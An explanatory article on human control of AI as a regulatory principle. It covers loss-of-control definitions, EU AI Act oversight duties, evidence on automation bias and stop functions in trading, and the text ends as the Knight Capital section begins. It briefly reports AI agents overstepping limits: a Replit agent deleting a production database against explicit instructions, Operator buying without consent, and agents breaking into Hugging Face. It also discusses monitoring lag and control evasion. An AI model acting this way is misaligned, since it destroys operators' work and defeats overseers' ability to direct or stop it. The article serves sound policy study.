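# Human control as a principle of AI regulation, and the risk that control passes to unaccountable actors or unstable systems

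## What it means for people to control an AI system

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people should remain able to direct an AI system, follow what it does and stop it. The worry behind this principle dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned that people would have to expect machines to take control once they surpassed human abilities. Stuart Russell repeated the warning in *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a United States Senate hearing in July 2023, and asked for a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires developers of the most capable models to report loss-of-control incidents, and a European Union code for such developers lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

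These texts identify the danger but do not settle what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of loss of control rarely establish what control people had to begin with. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none, either in writing on AI or in aviation, defence and nuclear power.

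### Four abilities

People control an AI system when they can set its goal, see what it does, decide whether to intervene, and make the intervention work in time. Controlling a room's temperature with a thermostat works in much the same way. Someone picks a temperature, a sensor reads the room, the device compares the reading with the target, and a heater comes on that is strong enough to warm the room before people get too cold.

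Setting an AI system's goal takes more than giving it an order. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end is explicit control, where the system carries out the literal words of a command. This is unsafe because a wish carried out literally can go wrong (Russell calls a badly specified objective the King Midas problem). At the other end is delegated control, where the system acts without a command, based on its guess about what people would approve of. In between, the system applies common sense to an order or works from a model of what the person probably wants. Each step away from explicit control gives the system more room to interpret and makes its behavior harder for its developer to predict.

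How well people can see what an AI system is doing depends mostly on how far the monitoring lags behind it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a company that uses AI agents to write its own software. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The modelled company is based on public documents, and the findings do not describe any particular firm. In the model, monitoring runs 30 minutes behind the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning can reach the human reviewer when the new code is already in use.

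Control also requires someone with the authority to decide and an independent view. In the public record, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment but none with the power to narrow it, though firms may well have such people and not disclose them. The independent view is harder to secure. An agent's code arrives with the agent's own explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it rather than whether the code is safe. This tendency is closely related to automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Carlucci and colleagues expect it to affect careful reviewers too, but they had no operational data to test this.

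The fourth ability is the easiest to take for granted. In the same analysis, a stop command that comes after the harmful output counts as an unsafe action, even if every component worked. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the company's procedure for approving a shutdown may have taken too long. Carlucci and colleagues therefore include a time limit in their definition of lost control. By that definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the system changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm.

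Engineers and lawyers distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Real deployments mix the two. In the modelled company, a person usually approves any command outside a pre-approved list, and automated monitors cover the rest. Diplomats who negotiate over weapons use their own term, "meaningful human control".

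Keeping a human in the loop protects people only if something outside the AI system blocks actions the human hasn't approved. OpenAI trained its Operator agent to ask for consent before purchases and other irreversible steps, so the safeguard relied on the agent itself. Stix and colleagues recount that a user told Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking.

### Speed and authority

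A person on the loop is always somewhat late. A short formula gives the cost of being late:

actions outside authority = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to pay refunds, and the system starts paying refunds that nobody authorised. The table compares two such systems, using invented numbers.

| Invented numbers | Slow system, wide authority | Fast system, narrow authority |
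| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per minute | 2 | 600 |
| Minutes to notice | 10 | 3 |
| Minutes to decide | 15 | 5 |
| Minutes to stop | 5 | 2 |
| Actions outside authority | 60 | 6,000 |
| Largest refund the system can pay | $1,000 | $10 |
| Most the shop can lose | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The staff react three times as fast to the second system, and the shop has cut the largest refund to a hundredth of its earlier size. The shop can still lose exactly as much, because the second system issues refunds so much faster. A lawmaker who limits what a system may do but ignores how fast it acts has addressed only part of the risk.

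Requiring a person to approve each refund reduces the count to zero in theory. But at 600 refunds a minute, that person has a tenth of a second for each one. The shop must either slow the system to human reading speed or accept approvals given without meaningful review. If the staff instead relied on monitoring with a 30-minute delay, as in the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the fast system would make 18,000 payments before anyone learned of a problem.

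The formula is crude. It assumes that agents act at a steady pace, but their pace changes when they launch further agents. It also treats all actions as equally harmful, although a single action can cause a disaster by itself.

### When control counts as lost

Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted an entire live production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Whether people lost control in this case depends on whose definition one uses.

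The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code's next sentence, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to comply with duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter, according to their statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Taken literally, the Code's wording covers the database case, in which a person gave an order and the agent did the opposite.

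In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large international group of experts, used a much stricter definition, which required systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The database case does not meet this definition, because people regained control easily. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, changed the last part to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", in the wording that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts. The change makes clear that control need not be impossible to regain, which the earlier wording left in doubt. The database case still does not qualify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

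By contrast, a 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal begins its list of loss-of-control scenarios with a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That would include the database case, unless the list's closing words about harm to humanity apply to every scenario on it.

Instead of drawing a single line, Stix and colleagues sort events into three categories by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded Loss of Control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict Loss of Control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and its main example is human extinction. The database case is a Deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control. They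 think the Code's drafters would agree, because the Code uses the label "systemic risk" only for harms with a significant impact on the EU market.

That is a persuasive reading of the Code. The line between Deviation and the other two categories is less well supported. The paper bases it on a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them detailed enough for a cost estimate. Eight were classed as Bounded and four as Strict. None fell below about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted figure at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The threshold therefore reflects the scenarios that writers chose to imagine, and writers on catastrophe seldom imagine small ones. The paper also uses one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so its graph has no place for an event that causes little financial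 loss but is permanent.

Another drawback of cost as a test is that people learn it last. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree that can build up through drift and dependency, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that it will emerge gradually. An operator five minutes into an incident cannot know whether it will cost a thousand dollars or a billion, but can answer the Code's question of whether anyone can still direct the system or shut it down. A measure of degree is more useful to a government deciding which incidents deserve a national response.

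None of these definitions covers how likely the event is. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They rated the evidence for loss of control, not how likely it is, as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but comes mostly from artificial tests.

### Losing control to a weak system

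Chin and colleagues think that most of this debate wrongly starts with the machine. They define control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning an honest lottery. The party that sets the goal may be a person, a company or a country. To stay in control, it must be able to change its goals, and it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. The people and machines it relies on must not work against one another.

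On this account, people can lose control without a machine gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than its staff can check loses some of its ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system runs the court. In another example, Air Canada's chatbot gave customers discounts against company policy. Neither case involves superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Chin and colleagues conclude that individuals and groups can lose varying degrees of control to systems well below that level, and add that such situations have existed for a long time.

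That conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. If control means getting what one set out to get, a strike or a flood can also take it away, and a regulator who had to log every such case would learn little. Stix and colleagues warn against "crying wolf" for this reason. The worry is partly answered by the fact that control comes in levels. Air Canada, for example, lost control of a discount but not of the airline. Some social theorists object more radically that nobody can command a society or a market from outside, only disturb it, so there was never any control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that these theorists' alternative, watching how a system behaves and adjusting the conditions around it, is itself a form of control.

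The account is most useful for understanding how a mediocre system can do serious damage. Such a system can produce more than people can check, as the fast refund system does. Barring only the most intelligent models would not prevent this damage.

### Whose control

Chin and colleagues treat control as always belonging to someone, and one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. Official definitions mostly don't specify who has control. The EU Code refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, is similarly unspecific when it refers to "human oversight" that fails to constrain an autonomous AI.

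At least four parties could be the people in control of an AI system: the operator, who runs it day to day; the developer, who built it; the state, which can make rules for both; and the public, which lives with the results. When the agent wiped the database, the person using it lost control of it for a time. The developer could presumably still alter or withdraw the agent, and the state and the public had almost no part in the incident. Uuk and colleagues explicitly adopt the developer's perspective, and call a system aligned "to a party" when it pursues what that party intends. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the reference point can be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice of party changes what counts as harm. If someone steals a company's model, the company loses property, while society, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, may face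 the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous tool.

The Safety Report's definition covers only systems "outside of anyone's control". If one official or one thief directs a powerful system and nobody else can do anything about it, the definition does not apply, because that person controls the system.

There are two dangers, and the usual term, "loss of control", covers only the first. The first is a system, or a group of interacting systems, that nobody can reliably direct, limit or stop. The second is an unaccountable controller, meaning a person, company or government that directs an AI system and that no court, regulator, board or electorate can effectively check. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that control is not good in itself, since self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. The two dangers can also occur together. According to the *International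 AI Safety Report 2026*, someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control.

Measures against one danger can make the other worse. The kill switch that Russell asked for works best if someone can use it immediately and without permission. But that person could also switch off a rival's model, or one that a newspaper depends on. Parliament can require a judge's signature first, but that delays the decision. At 600 actions a minute, the invented refund system would take another 36,000 actions for each hour of delay.

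Obedience raises a similar problem. A system that perfectly pursues its developer's objectives will remain controllable, as Uuk and colleagues note, and there is hardly any better protection against people losing control of it. But if the developer or the government behind it means harm, an obedient system helps them, because they no longer need clerks and soldiers who might refuse. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, breaks the developer's monopoly, but afterwards nobody can shut down every copy.

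Outsiders cannot judge whether a developer would stop its agents in time without knowing details such as how long it takes to get from an alert to an intervention and how many exceptions the company has made to its own restrictions. Publishing those figures in full could help an attacker. As a partial compromise, Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing aggregate figures and giving the complete data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The public would then depend on the auditor, so it would matter a good deal who appoints it and who can dismiss it.

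## The European Union's rule that people must oversee high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, a law that entered into force in August 2024, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. This oversight is the Act's main human check, and it takes place inside the organisation that uses the system. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The duty falls on both the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the company or public body that uses it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

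According to Mondaq's legal summary *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines explicitly keep an AI system in the high-risk category when a human reviewer is added, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. The guidelines also count AI agents that coordinate for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by dividing a decision among them.

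### What the provider must build in

The first of Article 14's five paragraphs requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Act does not define "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough, and how complex tests for compliance are likely to be.

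Under the rule's second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can easily foresee that a tired official might accept every recommendation without reading it. If that counts as misuse, the provider has to design for careless overseers too.

The third paragraph lets the provider use either or both of two kinds of measure. The provider can build a safeguard into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the reviewer has opened the file. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee check every refusal. The second kind costs the provider less and shifts the work to the deployer. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

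The fourth paragraph requires the provider to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. They must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Which state is safe depends on what the system is used for. For example, switching off a benefits office's fraud detector is safe for claimants if payments continue, but not if every payment has to wait for a fraud score.

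The wording on automation bias is weaker. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but they can be aware of it and still rely too much on the system. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also applies to the whole list, which leaves providers plenty of room to argue about how much they must do.

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks catch more errors because, if each person misses 20% of false matches and they work independently, both miss only 4%. The figure stays at 20% if the second person sees the first one's answer and simply agrees. EU or national law can waive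 the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

### What the deployer must do

Article 14 gives people the means to oversee high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. They must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

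Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect's face must usually get authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

If a deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 also requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. An overseer who keeps finding the same error therefore has grounds to demand more than a correction in each case. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, and Article 26 does not protect an overseer whose manager thinks they override the system too often.

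### When a human decision is only nominal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by having a person take the decision, but it cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk classification that way. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, tried to prevent organisations from involving a person in name only. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) require that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

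In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company ran the automated scoring and another made the human decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after the private German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also maintained that its customers made the actual decisions.

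The court held that SCHUFA's score could itself be a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. The German court that referred the case had also found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. When a third party relies so strongly on a score, the agency that calculates it is already making an automated decision. Otherwise people like OQ could be left without an explanation, because the agency would owe none if it had not made a decision, and the bank could not explain a score without knowing how it was calculated.

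Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this part of the argument depended on the factual finding about the banks. An organisation's own statistics can therefore help to show whether its staff really make the decisions. If staff follow the machine in 99% of cases, that is evidence that they do not, but not proof, since a very accurate system would produce the same figure. The judgment does not set a percentage or settle how closely a bank employee must look at a file before the decision becomes theirs.

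Article 22 generally prohibits such decisions, even if nobody complains. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the result. These rules may change. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, and the member states have since agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

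### A start date without a standard

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. These dates hold whether or not the technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

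Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design is significantly changed afterwards. This gives organisations a reason to install systems early and avoid significant design changes. Public authorities have less room to do so, because certain high-risk systems they use have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

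A harmonised standard would specify what "effectively" means in practice. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The only harmonised standard so far came out in October 2026, and it covers providers' quality management.

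The standard on oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October. The published contents list is encouraging, with headings on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, and the independence of the people who check biometric matches. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A benefits office that only buys and uses a system may find less in it about how to staff oversight.

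Until the final version appears, providers have to rely on the law itself and on guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guideline refers to the Act as it stood in 2024. It also matters who writes the standard, because committees of experts are turning a legal right into technical requirements. DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the draft. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

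### One reviewer and 200 claims a day

Suppose a benefits office buys a system that scores claims for likely fraud, and one employee reviews the 200 claims it flags each day. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so this system is high-risk if its scores inform those decisions.

In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 480 ÷ 200 = 2.4 minutes per claim. If breaks, meetings and record-keeping take two hours, that falls to 1.8 minutes. In that time the reviewer has to open the file, find out why the system flagged the claim, compare the claimant's documents, decide, and write down a reason. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, 200 checks take 50 hours, which is a day's work for more than eight people with six hours each for reviewing.

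Neither article sets a minimum time, and no court has applied them yet. The verdicts in the table are therefore based on an interpretation of the text and on six working hours per reviewer.

| Arrangement | Minutes per claim | Would it comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer sees a score and an "approve" button | 1.8 | No. The reviewer cannot interpret the output or reverse it, so the provider fails under Article 14. |
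| One reviewer sees the reasons and can override, but must clear all 200 claims | 1.8 | The provider may comply. The office probably does not, because Article 26 requires it to support the reviewer. |
| Nine trained reviewers see the reasons and can override | 16.2 | Probably, if managers accept overrides. |
| One trained reviewer decides the 20 claims where the office wants to stop payment, and the other 180 claimants get a request for documents | 18 | Probably, if payments continue while claimants look for their documents. |

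The Dutch tax authority used something close to the first arrangement. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how a risk model selected childcare benefit claims for manual review. The officials who reviewed them received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score.

The GDPR already applies to the office too. If the reviewer approves nearly everything in under two minutes, a court could follow the SCHUFA judgment and treat the score as the decision. The office would then need one of the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions. A national law could provide it, since the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which the law may authorise such decisions. That law would still have to give claimants a way to reach a human being, so the office would need staff with time to listen to them, even though it had tried to save that time.

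### Do overseers catch errors?

The rule is based on the assumption that a person who can override a machine will do so when the machine is wrong. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence for this assumption. That claim is too strong, but the evidence supports the assumption less than Article 14 implies.

A reviewer adds errors as well as removing them. Suppose that a share *e* of the system's flags are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *c* of these, but also wrongly clears a share *f* of the claims that the system flagged correctly. The share of wrong results after the review is

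e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

so the review helps only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f. Take a week of 1,000 flagged claims and a reviewer who catches half of the wrong flags and wrongly clears 4% of the right ones (again, invented numbers). If 10% of the flags are wrong, the review turns 100 errors into 50 + 36 = 86. If only 5% are wrong, it turns 50 errors into 25 + 38 = 63. The same reviewer improves the results of the worse system and spoils those of the better one. An office might still want the review in the second case, because 25 families who keep the money they are entitled to may matter more than 38 fraudulent claims that slip through.

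Experiments show much the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. It did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

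These experiments mostly tested advice on a single decision, and they measured average accuracy. An overseer could lower that average and still prevent the kind of rare disaster the oversight rule is meant to prevent. The experiments also used systems that are now old. Newer ones are better at many tasks, so more work now falls into the category where adding a person lowered accuracy.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the Commission's research centre, is the most relevant test of human oversight for the uses in Annex III. In the study, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.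 In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Article 26 relies on training, but wrong advice from AI can still mislead trained doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% in the group with correct advice. The trial was small, and it had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have prevented a larger drop.

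In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably to avoid the extra work. Attitude towards AI was the best predictor of performance, with sceptics catching more errors. An employer who picks enthusiasts to oversee a new AI system may therefore catch fewer of its errors.

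The option to disregard the AI is also less useful if people forget how to do the job without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

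People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the necessary skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. On a quiz afterwards, those with an AI assistant scored 50% and those without one scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most.

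In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and finds that they expect overseers to do things that people are mostly unable to do. Worse, he argues, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person is supposed to catch any mistakes.

The human overseer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the human in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly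 at fault, because she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that almost never needed her, and people are bad at staying attentive in such jobs. The AI Act does better on this point than many policies, because Article 26 places its duties on the deployer and none on the individual overseer, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer who had 1.8 minutes.

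### Getting more out of overseers

Defenders of oversight can answer that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that force people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Participants using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got the suggestion with an explanation. Participants liked these designs least, which may explain why few products have them.

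A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that people and AI can outperform the old procedure when the AI directs radiologists' attention to the cases that need it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*). Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, which had about 106,000 participants, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. This arrangement found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading than ordinary screening did. The trial did not compare it with AI alone, so it does not show how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

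AI agents need a different form of oversight because nobody can approve every step they take. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to require human approval at set checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends checking regularly that human oversight still works.

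The last row of the table applies this idea to the benefits office. The reviewer concentrates on stopped payments because a wrongly stopped payment can make a family lose its home, while a mistaken request for documents does limited damage. The weakness of this approach is that someone must decide in advance which steps are irreversible. A claimant who cannot read the letter asking for documents, or who is in hospital when it arrives, may lose the benefit through a step that the office had classed as harmless.

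Green would go further and reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. The AI Act does not require this of deployers, although providers may have to do some of it, judging by the heading on automation bias tests in the draft standard.

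Such evidence is not hard to collect. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording who notices. The benefits office could add ten fictional claims with known scoring errors to each day's 200. After 20 working days it would have 200 results, enough to measure a catch rate of around 50% to within about seven percentage points. This would take about 5% of the reviewer's time. The test would measure only the kinds of error the office had thought of, and a reviewer who knows about it may be more careful than usual. But an office that finds its reviewer catching one error in ten can no longer say that human review safeguards claimants, and it may have reason to suspend the system under Article 26.

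## Stop functions in automated trading

Trading programs send orders much faster than anyone could approve them, so financial law relies on automatic limits, which can block an order before it reaches the market, and stop functions, which cancel orders or halt trading. The United States has required brokers to have automatic limits since 2011, and the EU has required trading firms to have a stop function since 2018. In one well-documented case, trading programs that each worked as intended were unstable together because their reactions to one another amplified a disturbance.

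### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

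At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract based on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

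High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold anything for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. From 2:41 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and they also traded heavily with one another. This raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. But the extra volume did not mean that anyone wanted to keep the contracts. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

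A simplified model shows how such a loop can run away. Let B be the volume of unrelated trading per minute, and let m be the number of times each contract sold by the program changes hands within the minute. Then

volume this minute = B + m × 0.09 × volume last minute

If m is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If m is 12, the multiplier is 12 × 0.09 = 1.08, so volume grows by more than 8% every minute, and the program's sales grow with it. These values of m are invented, and real traders change their behavior as prices fall, but the example shows that volume can keep growing without any malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's audit records, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, and concluded that these traders did not cause the crash.

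By 2:45:27 the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. One second later, an automatic function at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

CME Group, the exchange's owner, testified that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such function, kept falling. The company had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but in their slides for a joint meeting, the SEC and CFTC (2010) also dated the rebound from the pause. Buyers might have returned at such low prices anyway, and one crash is not enough to show whether the pause caused the rebound.

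The trouble had meanwhile spread to shares because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the falling futures and sold shares. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) described widespread disruption within minutes. Other stop functions then made the disruption worse. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, to give staff time to check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that there were almost no buyers for some sell orders. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

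At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC's preliminary figures. Even this drop was too small to trigger the market-wide trading halt in force at the time.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, on 1 August 2012, software at a single firm caused a different kind of failure. The firm was Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of US share trading, and the software was its order router, which splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

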